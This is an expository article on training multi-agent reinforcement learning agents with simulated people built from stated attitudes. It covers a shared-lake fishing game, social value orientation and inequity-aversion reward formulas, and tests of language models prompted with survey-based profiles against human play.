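# Simulated people with stated attitudes as training partners for multi-agent reinforcement learning

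## What simulated people and stated attitudes are

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in an environment where the outcome also depends on what others do. The others may be programs or people, such as drivers at a junction or households on one electricity grid. An agent that will later work with people often trains with simulated partners instead, which are programs that take a person's part in the shared environment. Some simulated partners imitate people's recorded behavior. Others are based partly on stated attitudes, which are the values, beliefs and preferences that people report in questionnaires and interviews.

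Tilbury and Hoey (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Human Social Factors in Climate Change Mitigation*, made an early argument for taking attitudes into account. They proposed agents that would learn to influence how people respond to climate change, for instance through messages about energy use. Researchers usually demonstrate multi-agent learning on small social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by taking more now but everyone gains in the long run if all hold back. These games have only a few types of agent. Tilbury and Hoey argued that the method is harder to apply to people because they vary so much in their attitudes, motives, behaviour and power to affect the climate. They suggested starting the agents with a model of humans that has one kind of behaviour for people who would never change sides and another for people open to persuasion. Training would begin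 in simulation, and an experiment with tens of people would follow. They reported no results, but their plan includes most of the parts that researchers have since tested separately.

### A shared lake

A fishing game is one example of such an environment. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced it to test whether language models could manage a common resource, and *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) rebuilt it in a form small enough to describe completely. Five players share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every player asks for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tons. If the lake holds enough, they all get what they asked for. Otherwise, the fish are given out one ton at a time to players picked at random until the lake is empty. Whatever remains doubles before the next month, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons remain, the lake collapses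 for good. A game lasts twelve months.

The state is the situation at a given moment, here the stock of fish. An action is a catch that a player asks for. The reward is the number a learner tries to maximize over time, here the tons of fish it receives. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one line of a policy could be "when the lake is full, ask for 10 tons 90% of the time and 15 tons otherwise". A learner plays many games and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward.

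If each of the five players takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100 each time, and each player ends the year with 120 tons. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained five learners with a standard algorithm, rewarding each for its own catch. After a million steps, the learners asked for 48 tons each on average from a full lake, so they emptied it in the first month and got 20 tons each. Learners rewarded for the group's average catch kept fish in the lake for all twelve months. When trained with less random exploration, they also caught 113 tons each on average, though in unequal shares.

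A best response is the policy that earns most on average against given partners. Suppose four partners take 10 tons every month regardless of what happens, and the fifth player knows both the month and the size of the stock. The fifth player does best to take 10 tons a month for ten months, 15 in the eleventh and 50 in the twelfth, when no later catch depends on the stock. It catches 165 tons in total, while each partner catches 120. Now suppose the four partners ask for 50 tons each from the start. The lake will be empty within the month whatever the fifth player does, and asking for 10 tons would get it at most 10, so its best response is to ask for a large catch too. The policy an agent learns therefore depends on its training partners, and an agent trained with restrained partners may do badly with greedy ones.

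Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if one could accurately predict what people do in every situation, working with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. They added that most research on predicting human decisions had dealt with extremely simple games or single choices.

### Why researchers replace people during training

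The most obvious reasons to train agents with simulated people are cost and speed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps at about 30,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, or a little over a day. The researchers then tested the agents with 73 people, who each played six games of 200 steps and were paid an average of $19.46 an hour. If six games took half an hour, training one agent for 3 billion steps with human partners would take 2.5 million six-game sessions, 1.25 million hours of people's time and about $24 million in pay.

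Safety is another reason to use simulated people. An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and with real partners those mistakes affect people. Tilbury and Hoey cite a case in which households learned their neighbours' average energy use. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. A program learning from real households would have to raise some households' energy use to discover this effect. Tilbury and Hoey also worried about privacy and autonomy when agents use personal information to learn how to change people's behaviour. Simulation keeps the early mistakes away from people, but it does not remove that concern, because the agents are still meant to influence people.

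The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. This method, called self-play, requires no human data. It has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why this success need not carry over to cooperation. An opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help the agent, but a partner's mistake in a joint task hurts both players, especially if the agent did not expect it.

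Partners that train together may also settle on conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) defines a convention as a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Hu and colleagues give a small example of an arbitrary convention. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking to each other. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and score the full point. Agents from separate training runs have no way to agree on which of the nine to choose, and in the experiment they failed to coordinate. Strangers would do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but agents trained through self-play don't choose it because it is worth less.

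Larger games produce odder conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, Carroll and colleagues describe agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. No person would understand that immediately. In one Overcooked kitchen, their own self-play agents relied on everyone moving around the kitchen in the same direction, and kept colliding with people, who had no such preference. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the human partner filled the other. Such conventions help explain why self-play agents tend to do worse with human-like partners than with themselves.

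A high score is also no sign that an agent understands people's conventions. Fukushima and Puphal compared human Hanabi games with five levels of agent, each able to infer more from its partner's hints than the level below. None learned the human habit of giving hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Yet the top level scored 24.16 points, compared with 18.52 for the average human game. The human players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so they may not resemble casual players.

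Policies developed through self-play can also work well with partners from independent runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one kitchen of a harder version of Overcooked, self-play agents averaged 172 points with their own copies but only 36 with agents from separate runs of the same method. The study also tested coding agents, which are language models that write a policy as a program and revise it after trial games. These agents also received feedback only from self-play, but they were instructed to prepare for partners they had never met. In the same kitchen, policies written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with themselves and 191 with policies from independent runs. All the partners in this comparison were programs, so the result doesn't show how well the policies would work with people.

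Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) write in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that learning from live human feedback is expensive and that purely simulated training overfits to artificial conventions. To address both problems, they built human limits, such as slow reactions and imperfect perception, into the simulated partner, while other designers build in human attitudes.

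### What counts as a stated attitude

The American Psychological Association defines an attitude as "a relatively enduring and general evaluation" of a person, group, issue or other object, on a scale from negative to positive (quoted in *Mental health nurses' measured attitudes to people and practice*). On this account, a belief is instead agreement that a proposition is factually correct. Questionnaires collect both, so "stated attitude" is a broader term that covers whatever a person reports valuing, believing or preferring, as opposed to what the person is observed to do.

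Economists often prefer evidence from observed behavior. *How people know their risk preference* contrasts the study of revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices such as what people save or which lottery they pick, with the study of stated preferences, which researchers learn by asking people directly. At the lake, a player's catches are evidence of a revealed preference. The player's remark beforehand that everyone should get the same share is a stated attitude, even if the player then takes 50 tons.

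A personality trait is a general and lasting disposition, which psychologists usually estimate from many answers. Traits and attitudes are not sharply distinct. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* notes that researchers typically count "I trust others" towards agreeableness, one of the five broad traits in common use. A single answer to that item is a stated attitude, but researchers can combine it with other answers to estimate a person's agreeableness.

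Demographic labels such as age, sex and country show which groups a person belongs to, but not what the person thinks. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a paper on attitudes to retirement, compares simulated people built from these labels with ones built from survey answers.

With language models, it is also easy to confuse an attitude with an instruction. The prompts in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) separate the two, with a standing instruction to respond as the given person would in real life and a separate field that describes that person. If a designer wrote "take 10 tons a month" into the description, the simulated person's restraint would only show that the model follows instructions.

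### One answer and the twelfth month

Suppose a person answers "agree" on a five-point scale to the questionnaire item "I usually trust others in group settings", and then plays the fishing game. In round 12, the last month, the lake is full. The person's questionnaire answer does not determine how many tons they will ask for.

The item does not specify which group, and someone may trust colleagues but distrust four strangers at a lake. *When Do People Trust Their Social Groups?* (2019) handled this by asking separately about people's general disposition to trust and their trust in one specific Facebook group. *Trust Games and Beyond* reports that critics have also called the best-known trust question too generic. That question, from the American General Social Survey, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful.

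The answer also doesn't show whether trust makes a player take more or less. A player who trusts the others to take 10 tons each can safely take 10 as well, but can also ask for 50, because the others' restraint leaves 60 tons in the lake. The choice depends largely on whether "agree" expresses an expectation about other people or a wish to cooperate with them. In *Microfoundations of Social Capital*, Thöni, Tyran and Wengström (2010) tried to separate the two in a large internet experiment in Denmark, using a public goods game, which tests whether people contribute to a common good. Answers to the standard trust question reflected people's own preference for cooperating more than their beliefs about whether others would cooperate. That gives some reason to expect restraint from a player who agrees, though the statement here is worded differently from the standard question and the lake game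 has different rules from the public goods game.

A questionnaire answer also gives too little information to specify a policy. The rebuilt fishing game has ten possible levels of stock before collapse and eight possible catches. Since the probabilities at each level must add up to one, a policy that depends only on the stock takes 70 numbers to write down. A policy that also depends on the month takes 840, and describing a person who remembers who overfished in month 11 takes many more. The questionnaire item supplies one answer out of five. The rest has to come from a theory of how attitudes guide choices, the text on which a language model was trained, or records of how people played.

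Finally, a single move depends on the circumstances at the time. In *Variability in repeated economic games*, Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that choices in laboratory games reflect the current situation, whereas questionnaires aim to measure a person's average behaviour over a long period. If so, even honest respondents' answers would normally differ somewhat from their moves. The gap can be wide. In *The determinants of trust*, answers to a trust question correlated at only 0.13 with the money people sent in a trust game.

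### From questionnaire to trained agent

The route from an answer to a useful agent has five links.

1. Elicit the attitude. Researchers question a person and record the answers.
2. Convert it into behaviour. A designer turns the answers into a policy, which at the lake means a probability for every catch at every level of stock.
3. Let the simulated person act. The program plays in the environment, where researchers can compare its moves with those of real people.
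4. Train the agent. The learner plays many games with the simulated person and moves towards a best response.
5. Test with people. The trained agent meets real partners.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. A simulated person may reproduce someone's questionnaire answers but empty the lake when the real person would not. One that fishes much as people do may still have some small regularity that real partners lack and the learner exploits. Of these links, researchers have the most reason to skip tests with people, because they slow the work down. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends simulated people for rapid screening and early revisions, but not as a substitute for real participants, because simulations based on language models probably understate people's biases, fatigue, emotions and diversity.

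Designers have three main tools for turning an attitude into behaviour, which they can also combine: a reward function, a prompted language model, and a model fitted to recorded behaviour. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) prompts language models with profiles that describe how much weight each participant in an earlier experiment gave to other people's welfare.

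## Turning a measured attitude into a reward

The designer of a simulated person's reward function must decide how much that person cares about others. At the lake, a purely selfish player's reward is their own catch, while a more generous player's reward also depends on what the other four receive. Social value orientation (SVO) is psychologists' term for the weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own. It is the personality trait they have studied most in connection with cooperation in social dilemmas. They can measure it as an angle in degrees with a short task called the slider.

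### The six choices

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider, which has six items. In each, the respondent divides points with another person by choosing a position on a line. The table gives the two ends of each line and the most equal split among the nine options usually printed. The first number in each pair goes to the respondent.

| Item | One end | Other end | Most equal option |
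|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

The lines connect every pair of four points, each representing an idealised type of person. An altruist prefers (50, 100), a prosocial person (85, 85) and an individualist (100, 50). A competitor prefers (85, 15), accepting 85 instead of 100 to finish 70 ahead of the other person.

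To score the answers, a researcher averages the six amounts the respondent kept and the six amounts the other person got, and then calculates:

SVO angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

Subtracting 50 from each average means the angle is measured from (50, 50), the centre of the circle on which the four idealised points lie. The respondent in the table keeps 82.2 points on average and gives 74.7. Subtracting 50 leaves 32.2 and 24.7, which give an angle of 37.5 degrees.

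Murphy and colleagues calculated the angle that a perfectly consistent person of each type would score and placed the cut-offs halfway between neighbouring types. Scores below −12.04 degrees count as competitive, those from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, those from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, and those above 57.15 as altruistic. They advise using the angle itself where possible, because the categories discard information. But many people answer much as an idealised type would. In the human data used in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, 38% of people scored 35, 37 or 8 degrees.

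The scores are fairly stable over short periods. When 46 people took the slider twice, a week apart, their two angles correlated at 0.915, and 41 of them stayed in the same category. The ring measure, an older task of 24 choices, had a correlation of only 0.599 over two weeks.

The slider lies between a stated attitude and an observed choice. Respondents divide points instead of agreeing with a sentence, and a generous answer costs them money if the researcher pays out the points. Murphy and colleagues drew four people from each session by lottery and carried out one of each person's choices, at half a Swiss franc per point. But Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describe the other person in such tasks as hypothetical, and a generous answer costs nothing when the points are imaginary. Even when the money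 is real, the slider has no later rounds in which the other person can respond to the respondent's choice, as players at the lake can.

### How well the score predicts cooperation

Murphy and colleagues also gave the slider to 100 other people, who then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People with higher angles cooperated more often, with a correlation of 0.239.

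Larger reviews have found a slightly higher figure. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies that used various measures of SVO and found a correlation of 0.30. If half of all people were prosocial and half of all people cooperated, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65% of the prosocial people cooperated, compared with 35% of the rest. That is a useful difference between groups but a poor basis for predicting what one person will do. The correlation was 0.29 in games where players give to a common pool and 0.22 in games where they take from one. The lower figure is more relevant here because the lake is a game of taking.

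Pletzer and colleagues found a similar overall correlation, 0.317, across 39 samples with 5,521 people. Prosocial people expected more cooperation from others than selfish people did. People who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves (a correlation of 0.626), and this tendency also appeared among selfish people. In their statistical model, these expectations accounted for a little over a third of the link between SVO and cooperation. The data are correlational, so some people may have cooperated first and adjusted their expectations to match. A reward function built from an SVO score includes the person's concern for others but not their expectations, so a simulated person would have to get those from somewhere else, for instance from the partners it meets while it learns.

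How well SVO predicts behaviour also depends on the game. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, reviewed 770 studies of 51 traits in six economic games. SVO correlated with generous behaviour at between 0.28 and 0.40 where a player had a clear chance to exploit someone else. It was almost unrelated (−0.03) to how people respond in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder cannot exploit anyone, and rejecting an offer is more a way to punish unfairness. A simulated person built from an SVO score may therefore react unrealistically to greedy neighbours even if it divides fish plausibly.

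The reviews disagree about whether paying participants affects the correlation. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants for their choices and 0.23 in studies that did, which suggests that hypothetical games make the measure look more predictive than it is. Thielmann and colleagues found no such difference for SVO after accounting for the type of game, group size and whether play was repeated. Theirs is the later and broader review, but a designer who wants to predict behaviour with real stakes would be wise to plan for the lower correlation.

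### From an angle to a reward

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) built SVO into learning agents. They drew on interdependence theory from social psychology, which holds that people respond to the value they personally place on a game's payoffs, rather than to the payoffs set by the rules. The same rules therefore give a selfish player and a player who cares about others different incentives.

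Their method first describes how the rewards fell, using a reward angle:

reward angle = atan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0 degrees if the agent gets everything, 45 if it gets the same as the others' average and 90 if it gets nothing while others gain. Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

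The weight w sets how heavily the agent is penalized for missing its target angle. At w = 0, the agent is selfish. Often only one player gets an apple or fish at a time, which would make the angle jump around, so McKee and colleagues smoothed the rewards over time before calculating it.

Suppose a simulated person has a target of 30 degrees and must choose between two outcomes, (8, 2) and (6, 4), where the first number is its own reward. The reward angles are 14.0 and 33.7 degrees. The second outcome is much nearer the target but gives the agent two fewer units of its own reward. With the distances from the target measured in radians, the penalties are 0.279w and 0.064w, so the outcomes are worth 8 − 0.279w and 6 − 0.064w. These are equal when w is about 9.3. With w = 5, the agent values the outcomes at 6.6 and 5.7 and takes (8, 2). With w = 15, it values them at 3.8 and 5.0 and takes (6,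 4).

Two simulated people with the same SVO can therefore behave quite differently. The slider questionnaire gives only one number per person, but the formula also needs w. McKee and colleagues chose w by trying several values on groups of altruistic agents and keeping those that produced the most total reward, which were 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in the other. That is a sensible way to get agents to cooperate, but it isn't evidence of how strongly people hold to their preferred split.

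The value of w also depends on the units of the angles and the rewards. Measuring angles in degrees instead of radians moves the switch in the example from 9.3 to about 0.16. Counting the same fish in kilograms instead of tons multiplies the agent's own reward by a thousand but leaves the angles unchanged, so w would have to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect. A weight tuned for one game therefore can't be assumed to work in another.

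A designer also cannot copy the measured angle into the formula as the target, because the slider measures angles from (50, 50) and the reward angle starts from (0, 0). An individualist who on average keeps 92.5 points and leaves the other person 50 has a slider score of 0 degrees but a reward angle of 28 degrees. At the extremes, a perfect competitor's slider score of −16 degrees becomes a reward angle of 23 degrees, and a perfect altruist's 61 becomes 51.

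Both targets misrepresent the individualist, who cares only about their own points. A target of 0 degrees makes the agent mildly competitive, because it loses utility whenever anyone else earns something. A target of 28 degrees makes it mildly generous, because it loses utility when it keeps everything for itself. It would be better to fit the target and w together to choices people make in the game itself. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* avoids the conversion by putting a person's six choices and score into a language model's prompt.

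### Populations with mixed orientations

McKee and colleagues tested whether agents learn better policies when they train with others who have different orientations. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play one of two games. In HarvestPatch, players pick apples that grow in patches, and a patch dies permanently once someone takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In some populations, every agent had the same target of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. In the others, targets varied around an average between 15 and 75 degrees.

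The table shows the total reward for some of these populations, and a measure of equality that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
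| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Uniform populations of altruists earned a lot, but the rewards were very unequally distributed. Each agent wanted the others to have all the apples, but if every agent held back, nobody would get any. Most agents came to serve the group, while a few collected the rewards. Mixed populations largely avoided this, and their median agent earned more on average than the median agent in uniform populations (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

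It is harder to say how much of this was due to the mixing, but most of it seems to have come from a high average target. The uniform and mixed populations had the same average target only at 45 degrees, where mixing made little difference to total reward. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median earnings in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but there was no clear effect like this in Cleanup.

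In the two populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, higher targets led agents to spare the last apple in a patch more often and to clean more of the river. But the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied, so an agent with a target of 75 degrees shouldn't be taken as a model of a person who wants that split. The targets were also not human ones. Even a perfect altruist's slider answers come to only 51 degrees when measured from (0, 0), well below the average target in the most successful mixed populations.

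Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler reward with no w:

utility = own reward × cos(target) + mean reward of the others × sin(target)

Here the angle sets how much the agent values someone else's gain relative to its own. At 30 degrees, a ton for someone else is worth 0.58 of a ton for the agent. In the earlier example, (8, 2) is worth 7.9 and (6, 4) is worth 7.2, so the agent takes (8, 2), as it would at any angle between 0 and 45 degrees. An agent with the same angle under the 2020 formula would take (6, 4) if w were large enough.

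Removing w makes the formula easier to use, but the slider still doesn't give the correct angle. People who value another person's point at a fixed fraction of their own, anywhere between 0.43 and 1, all give the same six answers and score 37.1 degrees, though their exchange rates correspond to angles from 23 to 45 degrees. They may well choose differently from one another in a game with other payoffs.

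Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with targets from −15 to 75 degrees, and up to 90 in a five-player game. These agents developed clearly different habits, while selfish agents trained the same way behaved much alike. The researchers then trained a new selfish learner against each group and tested each learner with programmed partners it had never met. Learning from the diverse group helped in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. That learner cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, and scored 0.876 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.856 for the learner trained against selfish agents.

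In the prisoner's dilemma, training with the diverse group gave the worse result, 0.738 against 0.777. Its members varied in how much they cooperated but did not adjust to what their partner did. The best response to such partners is always to defect, and the learner did so even when it met partners who would have returned its cooperation. Training with the diverse group also gave a worse result in chicken, where the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way. In the five-player game, the learner that did best had trained against selfish agents at several stages of their development. Varying how much partners care about others evidently does not make up for a lack of partners who reciprocate, as many people do.

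### Inequity aversion

The main alternative to SVO is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard model in 1999. For two people, it can be written as:

utility = own reward − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. In the example, the agent is ahead by 6 in the first outcome and by 2 in the second, so the outcomes are worth 8 − 6β and 6 − 2β to it. The agent takes (6, 4) if β is above 0.5. Since the gap and the reward are in the same units, this threshold stays the same whether the players count fish in tons or kilograms.

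The two kinds of preference differ most clearly when the agent is behind. Suppose it can choose between (6, 14) and (5, 5). A prosocial agent under the 2023 formula takes the first, which is better for both. An inequity-averse agent takes the second if α is above 0.125, giving up one unit to remove a gap of eight. An inequity-averse agent might therefore overfish a lake to stop a greedy neighbour from getting ahead, which a purely generous agent would never do.

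A prosocial score on the slider does not show whether a person wants equality or the largest total, so it leaves open which model fits them. Someone who wants equality scores 37.5 degrees, and someone who wants the largest total scores between 37.1 and 52.9. Murphy and colleagues wrote nine optional items to separate the two. In six of these, the respondent has to give up some of the total to get an equal split, and in the other three every split has the same total. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, roughly half were closer to wanting equality and half to wanting the largest total. A designer who used only the six main items would have to guess which model fits each of these people.

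As a predictor of behaviour, a measured dislike of inequality does less well than SVO. Thielmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 with giving in the dictator game, in which one player simply decides how much to hand over, and about 0.12 with cooperation in social dilemmas. People may well care about both fairness and others' welfare, and Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined them in one formula:

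utility = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The share a is the weight an agent puts on its own reward, and ρ controls its concern for equality. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, which includes no concern for equality. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more, until only the worse-off player's reward matters. For example, suppose a = 0.7 and the agent chooses between (8, 2) and (6, 4), where its own reward is listed first. At ρ = 1, it values them at 6.2 and 5.4, so it chooses (8, 2). At ρ = −1, the values are 4.2 and 5.2, so it chooses (6, 4).

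Wei and colleagues trained pairs of these agents in a version of Cleanup in which attempts to clean failed half the time. In nine of ten runs, both agents learned to clean the river. Both inequity-averse agents learned to clean in only two runs. When agents were rewarded for the group's average earnings, this never happened, because one cleaned while the other ate. Changing *a* mainly affected how much cleaning the pair did, and changing ρ affected how evenly they shared the work and the apples. The combined agents also earned more in Harvest, a game of restraint similar to HarvestPatch, though that comparison used only one random seed.

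They too searched for settings that worked, and they settled on a = 0.3, which made each agent give its partner's reward more than twice the weight of its own. In the sample Murphy and colleagues used to check the slider, nobody's choices ranked the altruistic outcome first.

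## Giving a language model a person's stated attitudes

A reward function needs a number for each attitude, such as w or α, and questionnaires often don't determine that number. A language model can instead take the person's answers in words, along with a description of the situation, and return a move. The designer then doesn't have to write a formula linking attitudes to behaviour. That link now comes from patterns in the model's training text, so the designer has to check the model's moves against what people do.

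### From a profile to a move

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, built a simple partner of this kind for a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters stand on a five-by-five grid with two hares and a stag, which is worth more but takes both hunters to catch. The prompt contains the payoffs, each hunter's distances to the stag and the nearest hare, and an instruction to answer in one word. In one example, the model outputs "Stag". Adding only the sentence "You are risk averse" to the prompt changes the output to "Hare".

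Without such a sentence, the larger models played more like experts than like ordinary people. Justus and Baber measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 15 grids, two models scored 0.60 and 0.58 for agreement with game theory experts, while 30 human participants scored only 0.07. An agent trained with these models would have partners that are much more consistent than people.

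Simulated players also need a memory in longer games. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, found that simulated players forgot the rules when the prompt contained the full history of the game. Without the history, they changed goals from round to round. The researchers settled on a short summary of the previous round and two plans written by the simulated player, one for spending on the group and one for its own next goal.

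The output can be a single action or a probability for each action, which is what a policy requires. With some models, the designer can read the probability of each possible next word. If the prompt asks for X or Y and the model gives X 60% and Y 20%, the designer rescales these to 75% and 25%. The designer can also ask any model to write out its probabilities, but these may not match how often it would choose each action.

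In a small game, the designer can ask the model about every situation in advance. A game with six decision points and 56 profiles takes 336 prompts, and the simulated people can then play from a table of the answers. The lake has ten levels of stock and twelve months, so the same 56 profiles would take 6,720 prompts. If the players can talk or remember who overfished, the table becomes too large and the designer has to call the model at every move.

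### What to put in the profile

The easiest profile to write is a list of demographic facts, from which the model has to infer the person's attitudes. A short persona states the attitude directly, though in the designer's words. Survey answers come from the person but are limited to the options the researcher offered. An interview can add reasons and circumstances, and a Stanford study interviewed 1,052 people to build such profiles. A score such as SVO is compact, but the model has to interpret it correctly, so Slumbers and colleagues explained the scale in their prompts.

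Adding information about a person can make a simulation of them less accurate. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, simulated shoppers deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products at various prices. They began with 14 demographic variables and added measures such as spending habits, attitudes to risk and personality, until each profile had 30 variables. The error against real shoppers' choices first fell and then rose. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they stated the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Similarly, a line about environmental attitudes might make a simulated fisher more restrained than a person who holds those attitudes but doesn't think of them during the game.

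A profile can also fit one game and fail in another. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of people who hand over $6 to $9 in a $20 dictator game. An instruction to offer a random amount in that range would reproduce the data, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" could apply to both games.

They tested this idea with a game in which each player requests an amount of money between 11 and 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. They wrote prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and searched for the mixture that best matched fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested the mixture on 1,500 new games. A total of 4,500 people took part, and a few of them played each game once. On average across the games, the model gave the actions people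 chose 1.54 times as much probability with the mixture of prompts as without it. Personas based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched human choices in one version of the original game but failed on others.

Manning and Horton chose the weights of their population to match behaviour. The alternative is to draw profiles from a survey, as Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) did in *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*. They drew 100 personas from the shares of people with each demographic characteristic in a large American survey. Those shares don't show how often characteristics occur together. If 20% of people were students and 20% were over 65, drawing the two separately would make 4% of the simulated population students over 65. A designer can avoid this by drawing one real person's complete set of answers at a time.

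### Two Centipede Games

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* used complete sets of answers and compared the results with human play. In the Centipede Game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either passes or ends the game by taking three quarters of a pot, leaving the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, so the first player can take 30 at once, and the second can take 180 on the sixth and last turn. If the second player passes on that turn, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" version and half the pot in the "fair-end" version.

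In either version, a selfish second player would take at the sixth turn. A selfish first player who expects this would take 150 at the fifth turn rather than be left with 60. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player would take at the first turn.

People mostly did not play this way. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 164 people played the zero-end game and 162 played the fair-end game. In the zero-end game, players became about 12 percentage points more likely to take with each turn, and most games ended early. In the fair-end game, the chance of taking stayed near 20% throughout. If it were exactly 20% on every turn, 26% of games would reach the equal split.

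Eight language models played the same games: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, two versions of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4. Without profiles, the models' choices were much more predictable than people's. Three models took at nearly every turn. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn on. Updating the model alone may therefore produce a very different simulated population.

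The researchers then gave the models the human participants' slider answers, which came in 56 combinations. Each prompt listed one person's six choices, the resulting score and a label for the score's category. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities of taking at each turn, giving more weight to the more common combinations. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the models' probability of taking and people's.

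| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Error without profiles | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Error with SVO profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |

Qwen3.5-27B matched people best in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the fair-end game, each with an error of about 0.1. But in the zero-end game, only these two models were closer to people than a player who took or passed at random with equal probability. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models were closer than the random player.

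The random player does well partly because the models are too certain. If people take 40% of the time at some turn, a random player is off by 10 percentage points and a model that always takes is off by 60. The prompts asked for the choice a participant would most prefer, and a model can be nearly sure what the typical person would do even when many people do something else. Its probability then measures its confidence rather than how often people choose the action.

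A good match doesn't show that a model understood the game, either. GPT-5.4 Mini passed the comprehension test from the human experiment less than 23% of the time. The comparison was also between populations, so it doesn't show whether the model given one person's answers played as that person did.

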